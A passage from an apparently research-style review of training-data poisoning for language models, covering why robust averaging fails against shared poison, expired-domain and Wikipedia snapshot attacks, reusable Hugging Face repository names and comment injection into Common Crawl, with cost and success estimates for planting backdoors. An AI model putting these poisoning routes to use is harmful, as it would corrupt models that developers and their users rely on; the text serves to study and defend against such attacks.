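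These rules work when most peers are right and the wrong ones differ from them. Suppose five honest peers would propose 0.90, 0.97, 1.00, 1.04 and 1.10 for some parameter after training on clean text, and the poison in a shuffled corpus lowers each proposal by 0.05. The plain average falls from 1.002 to 0.952, the median from 1.00 to 0.95, and the trimmed mean from 1.003 to 0.953. Each result falls by the full 0.05 because subtracting the same amount from every value subtracts it from the result. A norm limit doesn't help either, because none of the updates is oversized.

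Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove a general limit of this kind. They consider n workers, f of whom may hold nothing but poisoned data. Each of the others has m examples, and an attacker may have corrupted b of them. Whatever method the system uses, there are cases in which its extra loss on the clean data is at least proportional to

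(f/n)·(ζ²/μ) + (b/m)·(σ²/μ)

Here ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another, σ² measures how much the gradients of single examples vary within one worker's data, and μ describes how quickly the loss rises away from its minimum. If no worker is wholly poisoned, f is zero and the left-hand part disappears. The right-hand part remains, and it does not contain n, so recruiting more honest workers does not reduce it.

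An honest update on poisoned data passes the checks because several explanations can fit the same data. Suppose an attacker may have corrupted any two of ten examples, eight with the value 0 and two with the value 5. If the attacker planted the 5s, the honest examples average 0. If the attacker planted two of the 0s, the honest examples are six 0s and two 5s, which average 1.25. Any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.625 in one of these cases. Giving the same ten examples to a thousand workers adds no information about which case is true.

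The proof covers attackers who want to raise the overall loss, and it assumes a better-behaved loss function than a large language model is likely to have. A backdoor may barely change the loss on clean text, so the formula does not measure how much harm a backdoor would do. The proof does support the narrower point that comparing workers cannot remove poison that they all share. To reach the limit, Farhadkhani and colleagues have each worker compute a separate gradient for every example and trim the extreme values before sending anything, so the comparison is between examples instead of workers.

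The five-peer example assumes that the poison reaches every peer in the same round. With only 250 poisoned documents in a run the size of Covenant-72B, a round would rarely contain more than one, held by a single peer. A median or trimmed mean might then suppress part of the poison's effect, in the parameters where that peer's value was extreme. Either method would also suppress a true but rare fact that appeared in only one peer's text that round. Covenant-72B used a plain average after scaling the updates by their median norm, and an update in which more than 99.99% of the tokens are ordinary should have an ordinary norm.

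A defence that works against a single attacker can depend on the other participants having clean data. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, each participant trains an adapter, a small add-on to a shared model, and exchanges it with its neighbours. One participant that poisoned its own model could pass a backdoor to neighbours that had never seen a poisoned example. The defence, CHORUS, lets each participant reject suspicious adapters. Among the attacker's neighbours, it cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered tests in which the model did what the attacker wanted) from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Those results are little evidence of how CHORUS would perform in a run where every participant draws on the same poisoned corpus and the backdoor does not come from any one neighbour.

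### Poison bunched in one shard

The argument about robust averaging depends on shuffling. If an operator cuts a crawl into shards in the order the pages arrived, most pages from one website may end up in the same shard. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 equal shards and 0.005% of its tokens are poison. Shuffling would leave each shard about 0.005% poison, but without it, all the poison could end up in one shard and make up half of it.

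The share of poison then differs between peers, so the gradient formula needs a separate value for each. For peer i,

expected gradient = (1 − εᵢ)·g_clean + εᵢ·g_poison

where εᵢ is 0.5 for the peer that gets the bad shard and zero for everyone else in the round. Its update may now stand out. A median or trimmed mean could discard much of it, and a validator that scores updates by their effect on random text might well rank it last. Exact recomputation would still pass it, since the peer did precisely what the run asked of it.

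Leaving a corpus unshuffled would be a poor way to find poison, however, because a shard full of Finnish or computer code also yields an update unlike the others. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) reports that robust rules of the time could fail to converge on a good model when honest workers held different kinds of data, even with no attacker present. Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet on the assumption that each peer trains on a random sample of the same data, which is why they expect valid updates to have similar norms. Shuffling makes honest updates comparable, but it also removes the chance that a poisoned shard will stand out.

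Bunching poisoned samples together may also make each one less effective. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. In the batches that contained poison, they poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples. At higher densities, the backdoor took more poisoned samples to work. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poison, and packing the samples into fewer batches gives it fewer steps. The experiment did not cover a case that could arise in a volunteer run, where a peer with a badly poisoned shard takes 30 poisoned steps in a row before its update is averaged with others.

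### What the checks do catch

Recomputation is good at finding a peer whose data differs from the checker's. The peer's download may be damaged, an intruder may have changed the file on its disk, or the peer may have slipped in documents of its own. If the checker has the right shard, the two results differ. Verde can settle the dispute with a short proof, built from the hashes in a Merkle tree, that a piece of data belongs to the data the client specified. Only the machine that used the specified data can produce this proof.

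A check on a participant's update must cover the data as well as the arithmetic. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that when every participant ends up with a personalised model, any attack with false gradients can be turned into an attack with false data. A malicious peer that has to compute its gradient correctly may therefore still do damage if it can choose the text.

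Checks that need less computation find large differences more easily than small ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how an outsider could confirm which data a trainer had used. Its method relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on text it has just seen. With a sample of 1% of the training data, the method could distinguish honest stretches of GPT-2 training from stretches in which the trainer had secretly skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the text.

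This test missed secretly added text because the verifier did not know which passages to try. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the parameters changed by a suspiciously large amount, and repeating the stretch confirmed that something was wrong. But Choi and colleagues warn that a check that takes much less computation than the training itself will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples. They also say that their method cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor.

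Even exact recomputation can detect altered data only if the checker has a correct copy. If somebody alters a shard in the run's shared storage before either the peer or the validator downloads it, both will use the altered text and their results will agree.

### A peer that removes the poison

A checker that rejects any departure from the assigned data will also reject a helpful one. Suppose a volunteer reads part of a shard, finds an obviously planted document and leaves it out. The likely consequences below are inferences from the published rules, not measurements.

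Exact recomputation would reject the update because a single missing document changes the hash. If another machine had trained on the full shard, Verde's referee would find that the cleaned batch did not belong to the specified dataset and accept the result that included the poison. Su and colleagues' approximate check targets differences large enough to show in the gradients, so an update that omits one document might pass, but one that omits many probably would not. A provider that failed a check would lose its payment and some or all of its deposit.

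Loss scoring is less strict, but it still gives a higher score to the peer that trained on the poison. Suppose the validator samples 100 passages from the assigned data and one is poisoned. Training lowers the loss by 0.006 on each ordinary passage and by 0.5 on the poisoned one, because the model has more to learn from an unusual text. The peer that trained on everything averages about 0.011, and the peer that left out the poison averages about 0.006. If the score on random text is 0.003, both pass the sign test, which ignores the size of the gap.

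If 50 of the 100 passages are poisoned, the peer that removed them improves only on the other 50, and its average falls to 0.003, the same as the score on random text. It would then pass the sign test only about half the time, while the peer that learned the poison would pass easily. Over many such rounds, the filtering peer's running average would drift toward zero, as it does for a peer that submits copied updates.

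Requiring peers to train on every document they are assigned could harm the run. When the corpus is large and the peers go through it only once, each document may be assigned to a single peer in a single round, so one careful volunteer could keep a poisoned document out of the model by skipping it. But the operator has a good reason for the rule, because a checker cannot tell from the update alone whether a peer removed a planted document or every article critical of a certain company. A volunteer who finds poison can report it, and the operator can then delete the document from the shard for everybody, so that peers and checkers work from the same cleaned copy.

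## Expired domains, reused names and timed edits

An operator who deletes a poisoned document from a shard protects the run only if every peer then downloads the cleaned version. The operator can't ensure this when a dataset's files link to other people's websites, because the material there can change after the operator inspects it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe two attacks that rely on such changes and estimate how much of a dataset each could affect. They assume an attacker with little money, no special skill and no help from the dataset's maintainers. A 2024 revision updated the prices and added three datasets.

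### Lists of addresses

LAION-400M, a dataset for training models on captioned pictures, is a list of about 408 million web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the websites. Publishing only the list avoids the cost of storing the pictures and some privacy and copyright problems.

The list of addresses stays the same, but whoever controls a website can change the picture at an address. In split-view poisoning, an attacker does this after the maintainer has compiled the list, so later downloaders get a picture the maintainer never saw.

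An attacker could do this by breaking into a website, but buying an expired domain is often easier. The owner of a domain name, such as example.org, has to keep paying to renew it. If the owner stops, anybody can buy the name and control every address under it. Suppose a gardening club had 5,000 photographs of roses on its website, a dataset listed their addresses in 2021, and the club let its domain lapse in 2022. A new owner could answer requests for all 5,000 addresses with a picture of something else. Everyone who downloaded the dataset from then on would receive that picture with a caption about roses. The new owner would not need to know when people were going to download the dataset. However, they could not change the captions, which are part of the list, or the copies that people had already downloaded.

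To measure how much of a dataset somebody could take over in this way, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a company that sells domain names also listed it for sale. They left out names held by squatters, who buy lapsed domains to resell them, because buying from them can be slow and expensive. They worked out how many pictures a buyer could control with a given budget by starting with the domains that cost least per picture.

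Three of the datasets contain faces labelled with names, and the other seven pair pictures with captions. The last column gives minimum values, based on July 2023 prices.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
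| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

The oldest lists have decayed most, but even a small share of the largest lists is a lot of pictures. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled only about five times as much of LAION-400M.

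New lists are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, during the study, a buyer could already have controlled 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some of the websites collected early on had lapsed before the release. The revised paper adds three datasets that came out in 2023, after the first version had described the attack. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains, and none of them included hashes that would let downloaders detect replaced content.

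The researchers also tested whether so few pictures could affect a model. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each label took 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains that could be bought. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture and trained a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases, though each set of 1,000 was about 0.00025% of the pictures in the dataset. A similar attack on ten harmless pictures got a safety filter to classify about 90% of them as unsafe. The percentages are rough because each test had ten cases, but they show that the attack can work even though the attacker cannot edit the captions.

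### Who downloads the lists, and has anybody attacked them?

A swap made in 2023 harms nobody if everyone downloaded the dataset in 2021. To find out how many people were still downloading the ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests to those domains for a year. They answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing.

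The server received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses that they controlled, including at least one on each of the six domains. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for pictures in the dataset. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 visitors a month to 64.

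The remaining visitors typically requested the pictures in the order of the list. That order is random, so almost the only reason to follow it is to download the dataset. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because they missed anyone who split a download between several internet connections. People seldom downloaded the billion-picture lists in full, but they downloaded smaller datasets that other groups had drawn from them. A swapped picture could therefore reach people who had never heard of the original list.

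The researchers then looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different pictures. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, they checked the domains with more than ten pictures. One domain fit this description, and its new owner was a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, added two more domains. Their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily, and the pictures were the same but saved in a different format.

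LAION-400M was harder to search because pictures on the web often change. By August 2022, less than a year after its release, 183 million of its pictures had changed noticeably, across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

This is good evidence against a large, careless attack on these two datasets before late 2022, but weaker evidence against a small one. The sample covered a few thousand domains, about a thousandth of those with changed pictures, so it could easily have missed an attacker who needed only 1,000 pictures.

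Nobody appears to have published a newer count of expired domains in training datasets, but the security company Infoblox has counted how many expired domains new owners register overall. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, new owners took over roughly 65,000 expired names daily from January to June 2026, and these made up nearly 20% of the domains registered in that period. One group controlled more than 10,000 domains, and Infoblox estimates that it had spent over $7 million on expired names. Such buyers want the visitors and reputation that a domain keeps from its previous owner, often to run scams. Infoblox did not study datasets, and these buyers probably affect them mostly by accident, as the squatter with the advertisement did.

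In a volunteer run, a swap could also make an honest peer look dishonest. Suppose peers download the pictures in their shards directly from the listed addresses. Peer 12 downloads its shard in March, a domain's new owner swaps the pictures in April, and a validator downloads the same shard in May to repeat the work. The results differ, and the validator blames peer 12, which has the clean copy. If both download after the swap, their results match and the validator misses the poison. An operator can avoid the false accusation by downloading everything once and giving all participants the same files, but those files will contain the poison if the operator downloads them after the swap.

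### Edits timed to a snapshot

The buyer of an expired domain can keep a poisoned page online for as long as the registration lasts. On Wikipedia, anybody can change an article, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article just before a scheduled copy of the site is made, so the copy contains the edit even if an editor removes it soon afterwards.

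Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live pages for training data, so datasets use the complete snapshots it offers for download. At the time of the study, the English edition started a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own range of articles in numerical order, and the whole snapshot took nearly a day.

Each snapshot copied articles in the same order and at nearly the same pace, so a program that reached an article six hours into one snapshot would reach it about six hours into the next. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also published the start time and progress of each snapshot. Carlini and colleagues worked out past copying times from the public edit history by checking which edits made it into a snapshot and which came too late. These reconstructed times were off by at most 27 minutes on average.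 Most predictions for the following snapshot fell within about half an hour of the reconstructed times, so the researchers estimated that an attacker's prediction would typically be off by no more than an hour.

To estimate how long a malicious edit would survive, they studied existing edits, since vandalising Wikipedia as an experiment would have been unethical. They went through all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, picked out those whose comments said they were undoing something, and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the undone edits had lasted five minutes or less, but 32% had lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day, which raised the average to 2.5 hours.

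An attacker who edits too late misses the copy, and one who edits too early gives the editors time to undo the change. The researchers gave every article a score:

score = (chance that the edit survives until the latest possible copying time) × (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0)

The estimated share of Wikipedia that the attacker could poison is the average score over all articles. If four articles score 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate is 15%. If a program could have copied an article at any time between 14:00 and 15:00, an edit at 14:10 scores zero, although it might have been in time. An edit at 13:50 has to survive until 15:00, although the program might have copied it at 14:01. For the English Wikipedia, the best timing the researchers tried gave an estimate of 6.5%.

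This figure is for an attacker who edits every article in the encyclopedia, several million of them, within about a day without being blocked. Carlini and colleagues say that edit limits and bans would probably prevent this. The figure is more realistic as the chance, about one in 15, that a single edit to a random article gets into the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot, and that many bad edits in a day would probably attract attention.

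Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The researchers chose the best timing with hindsight, which a real attacker could not do, although an attacker could predict it well from past snapshots. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again or choose articles that few people watch. They also measured survival times only from edits that somebody undid. This leaves out plausible false sentences that nobody noticed, so subtle poison may last longer than the estimate assumes.

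The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and larger corpus. Even an attacker who edited every article would poison only 6.5% of that 1.5%, or about 0.1% of the Pile.

Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and in 22 of them an attacker could have poisoned a larger share than in English. The estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Copying a small edition takes less time and its articles change less between snapshots, so the copying times are easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text to train on. Such poisoning could affect volunteer projects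 like the Bengali run of 2021 if they take much of their text from a small edition.

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and people there acknowledged it. Copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back until editors have reviewed it, would make malicious edits much harder to time. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* reports that several countries' agencies issued joint guidance on AI data in 2025 that warns of both attacks.

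### Corpora that contain the text itself

The ten datasets in the original study all consist of image URLs. Text takes up much less space, and large public corpora for language models, such as FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, usually contain the text itself, collected by a crawler. People who download these corpora don't visit the original websites, so the attack that costs $60 against LAION-400M doesn't work in the same way.

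When a corpus is distributed as crawled text, an attacker can poison it through a web page only by controlling that page before the crawl. Suppose Common Crawl copies a page in March, a team releases a corpus compiled from that crawl in September, and the peers in a volunteer run download the corpus in December. If somebody buys the page's lapsed domain in February and replaces the page, the poisoned text can enter the corpus. If they buy it in April or October, the corpus will still contain the text from March. If the team had released a list of addresses instead, the peers would fetch the live page in December, and a replacement made after any of these purchases would reach them all.

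The protection covers only text already in the files. If the team later adds a crawl from the following January, that crawl can include a page that changed owners in October.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that FineWeb, DCLM-baseline and C4, an older text corpus, all take their text from Common Crawl. An outsider can therefore affect all three through a page that is poisoned when Common Crawl copies it. Its operators return to the web for each new snapshot. The new owner of an expired domain can leave a poisoned page online until the crawler next visits, without having to predict when that will be, because no editor will undo the change.

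Carlini and colleagues warn that Common Crawl may have weaknesses similar to Wikipedia's, but they don't estimate how much of it an attacker could poison, as they did for Wikipedia (6.5%). They also think it is harder to defend. People who download images from a list can check each one against a hash of the original, and Wikipedia has editors who remove bad changes. Common Crawl has no trusted originals of the pages it collects and no editors to check them. Honest websites can also change completely between visits, so a large change is no reason for suspicion.

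One possible defence is to trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would work poorly for text, because compilers of text corpora usually remove repeated passages, and keeping only repeated ones would discard most original writing.

An attacker does not need an expired domain. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online propaganda, reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that Common Crawl contains material from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. The crawler collected it from the network's own sites. A lapsed domain may already be in the crawler's records and have links from other websites, but a new site can gain both with time.

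### Repository names that somebody else can register

Even when a corpus contains its own text, people have to download it, and they usually request it by name. Many use Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets in online folders called repositories. A repository's full name combines its owner's name with the name of the repository, as in the made-up example "riverlab/old-newspapers". A program that requests this name gets whatever the platform currently stores under it.

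Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a repository name on Hugging Face can end up with a different owner. When an owner deletes an account, the account name becomes available again, and anybody can register it and create a repository with the old repository's name.

If the owner deletes the account, users' programs stop working, and somebody may look into the reason before a stranger takes the name. Users get no such warning if the owner first transfers the repository to another account. Suppose Riverlab merges with a larger institute, moves its repositories there and then closes its account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so every program keeps working. If a stranger then registers "riverlab" and creates a repository called "old-newspapers", the stranger's repository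 takes priority over the redirect. The programs still work, but they now download the stranger's files.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face. In both catalogues they found models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded their own model and had the service run it. Code inside the model gave them access to the environment it ran in, and they removed the code after the test. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could register.

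Their tests covered models, but earlier work shows that the weakness extends to datasets. Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* described the problem in 2023. The company renamed one of its accounts, saw that Hugging Face redirected requests to the new name, and then found that it could register the old name from a different account. The Information quoted the company's Caspi as saying that the danger arises when someone registers a new model or dataset under the old name. Hugging Face replied that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets after a rename. By that description, less popular datasets would not be protected.

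Saraf and Balassiano reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI, but this doesn't protect people who download files directly from Hugging Face. In September 2025, the researchers wrote that anyone could still register a deleted name and that the risk remained. They advise developers to request an exact version of a repository or keep a copy in storage they control.

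A takeover of FineWeb is unlikely, because Hugging Face staff publish it. The danger is greater for the lesser-known copies that volunteer runs may use. Suppose a small project converts a corpus to tokens, uploads the result under its own account and closes the account a year later. Another group then starts a run whose code still requests the files under the old name. If a stranger has registered the account name, every peer and every validator downloads the stranger's files. Shard assignments work as usual, and recomputed results match because everyone has the same files.

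If the stranger took over the name mid-run, the change would be easier to notice. Peers that saved their shards earlier would have the old files, and peers that joined later would have the new ones. A validator that compared their work would detect a disagreement, but it could not determine from the results alone which files were right. These scenarios follow from how the platform handles names, and the published demonstrations have involved models and test accounts, not a corpus in use.

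## Comments and other outside text that reaches a web corpus

Comment sections let visitors add text to somebody else's page, so an attacker who uses them doesn't need to find a lapsed domain to buy or time a Wikipedia edit to land just before a snapshot. Placing text on other people's pages through comments, forums or similar open features is called third-party injection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such text would reach a training corpus.

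The threat model is an attacker with the access of an ordinary web user, who cannot see the training data and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. The attacker can still run the filtering tools that makers of open corpora publish, and can post on many pages in the hope that some posts get through.

### From a comment form to a corpus

Suppose a stranger leaves a comment under a blog post about repairing bicycles. When Common Crawl next visits, it stores the page's HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. The HTML contains the article and the comment, along with menus, links and code for advertisements. A program called an extractor then picks out the readable text and turns it into one document.

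Extractors differ in what they keep. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), DCLM-baseline used Resiliparse and FineWeb used Trafilatura. Both programs have a setting to include or exclude comments.

The document then has to pass several filters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the filters used to build Dolma 3, the public corpus on which the Olmo 3 models were trained. Rules remove documents that come from blocked addresses, are too short or too long, or contain too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A language classifier then keeps only English documents. Another classifier, trained on examples of useful text and of ordinary web pages, scores the quality of each remaining document, and the compilers favour those with high scores.

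These filters accept or reject whole documents. A 40-word comment under a 1,500-word article will therefore usually pass or fail along with the article.

### Following 100,000 pages

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for traces of comment systems and detected comments on 3.4% of them. Posting on real websites could have harmed the people who use them, so they worked on saved copies. They replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Resiliparse and Dolma 3's filters.

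They also installed WordPress, the most common comment platform in the crawl, on their own machines. Its default settings let people comment without an account, and these comments appeared in the extracted text.

The table applies the measured rates to 100,000 crawled pages, on the assumption that an attacker tries to comment on all of them.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
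| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

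or 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but the rates they measured multiply to 0.13%.

The wording of the comment had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. With the original comments, 7.2% of pages passed, compared with 5.5% after the replacement, a gap the researchers do not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived. Survival did not improve significantly, as expected if the rest of the page mostly determines the outcome.

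### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. *Olmo 3* lists 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion. Comments could therefore affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes.

However, the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of what remained after most of the filtering. Dolma 3's rule and language filters kept about 15.4% of crawled documents. If they kept the same share of the table's 100,000 pages, 15,400 would remain, and the 284 with an inserted comment would be 1.8% of them. This figure is rough because removing duplicates would change it, but it suggests that the original comparison understates the reach of comments.

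A single attacker would achieve far less than either figure suggests. The 0.13% assumes a comment on every page that has a comment section. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in that crawl, and 3.4% of them is about 73 million. The 6.5% estimate for the English Wikipedia relied on a similar assumption.

### What 250 documents would take

An attacker who wants a certain number of poisoned documents in the corpus can divide it by the chance of success. For 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, this gives

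250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of these pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. That is more than the roughly 3,800 edits an attack through Wikipedia would need, but the attacker could post the comments over months, on thousands of websites whose owners don't share information with each other.

The first assumption behind the 190,000 figure is that every page with comments accepts posts from strangers. In a separate sample of 100 archive files from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (23%) had forms that worked without an account. If the same share held for the original 3.4%, an attacker who registered no accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages.

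But comment systems also seem to be more common in that second sample. An average file from the December crawl holds about 21,600 pages. If the researchers scanned all 100 files in full, about 17% of the pages had a comment system and 3.9% had an open form. The 3.9% is close to the original estimate of 3.4%, so the two corrections may roughly cancel out.

The estimate also leaves out moderation. A saved page does not show whether a spam filter would block a new comment or the owner would delete it, so Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the number of usable pages. If only one comment in four stayed up until the crawler came, the attacker would need to post four times as many.

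HalfLife starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so a new comment on one of them enters a corpus only if a later crawl includes that page again. Of the 2.16 billion pages in the December crawl, 64% were return visits, and Common Crawl had never visited the other 783 million before. The crawler therefore returns often, but a commenter cannot count on it for any one page.

Other corpora may give different results, since HalfLife tested only Dolma 3's filters. Li and colleagues processed the same crawled pages with three extractors and then applied DCLM-baseline's filters to each set. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one of the three extractors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 8.7% of a sample of raw Common Crawl pages survived FineWeb's filters and only 0.2% survived DCLM-baseline's. Getting 250 comments into DCLM-baseline could therefore take many more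 attempts, although 250 documents would also be a larger share of a smaller corpus.

HalfLife counts a page as poisoned if it contains one surviving comment. Souly and colleagues used much longer poisoned documents, so 250 short comments might have less effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on such comments and found that the models' preferences shifted, but they did not test whether 250 comments would plant a backdoor.

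### Planted text in a released corpus

Some deliberately bad text from websites has already reached a released corpus, though not through comments. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examines tools that website owners use to serve AI crawlers generated nonsense or text with deliberate errors. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that served such text.

FineWeb's latest release ends with a crawl from June 2025, so the researchers looked for older pages from one of these sites. They searched the parts of FineWeb that come from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page of generated nonsense. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from that site in the two crawls. The researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of the site's archived pages. At that rate, about one of the 36 would reach FineWeb.

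The test covered only one page, but the match supports the kind of calculation HalfLife relies on, in which researchers rebuild a corpus's filters and estimate what would pass. The test does not measure how easily strangers can post, because the makers of the tools ran all three sites.

The same study suggests that filters miss such text because they measure how a text is written, so a false statement in good prose can score well. The researchers checked 158 text samples from a service that inserts deliberate errors and found at least one error in 70% of them. FineWeb's filters let through 13.0% of the service's text, C4's 50.8% and DCLM-baseline's 0.1%. Nearly all the rejected text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter. Much of it resembled technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and FineWeb's filters rejected real documentation even more often. DCLM-baseline's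 quality classifier, applied by itself, scored 42.6% of the faulty text above the threshold for keeping a document, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

### Why advertisements do not get through

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, and an advertiser can place ads on a huge number of websites through one advertising network. Graf and colleagues applied HalfLife to these automatically placed ads and found them unlikely to reach a text corpus.

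Common Crawl stores the HTML that a server sends, before any of the page's scripts run. That HTML usually includes comments but not advertisements. An advertisement's place is held by an empty slot and a script that fetches the advertisement from the advertising network when a reader opens the page. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. Almost 93% were empty placeholders, most of the rest were impossible to classify, 0.15% were image banners, and none contained a text advertisement.

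Some companies collect web text with crawlers that run scripts as a browser does, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser and found 40,746 advertising slots. Most of the slots filled this time, but 76% of them displayed their contents in an embedded frame from another website, which browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading. Another 5.6% put text directly on the page, but it was all automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray program code, and no advertiser had written any of it.

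The result covers only advertisements that a network places automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other paid text that a site owner approves individually, because an attacker would struggle to place them in large numbers. A crawler would store a sponsored article like any other article.

### What volunteer runs inherit

An operator who adopts a public web corpus for a volunteer run also takes on whatever got through its filters. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe building FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots with steps similar to those in HalfLife. They removed pages from blocked addresses, filtered for quality and repetition, and kept text that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English, the same threshold Graf and colleagues used.

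The way duplicates are removed from a corpus can also favour a planted comment. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, because models trained on the resulting data performed better than models trained on data with duplicates removed across all snapshots. If the bicycle post stays online with its comment through five snapshots, it could therefore enter FineWeb five times.

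The Dolma 3 pipeline removed duplicates across crawls and kept the most recent version of nearly identical documents. If Common Crawl copied the bicycle post in 2021 and again in 2024, after the stranger had commented, the 2024 copy would replace the 2021 one. If the comment made the two copies too different to count as duplicates, both would stay.

Graf and colleagues warn that languages with few web pages are easier targets, as with the smaller Wikipedias. They add that attacks on open corpora are easier to plan because the makers publish their sources and filters.

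In all these cases, the crawler copies the comment along with the page before anybody publishes a hash. The compilers' hash for the bicycle post's shard therefore covers the comment too, and peers and validators that check their downloads against it will find nothing wrong.

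## How much poison it takes and what it does to the model

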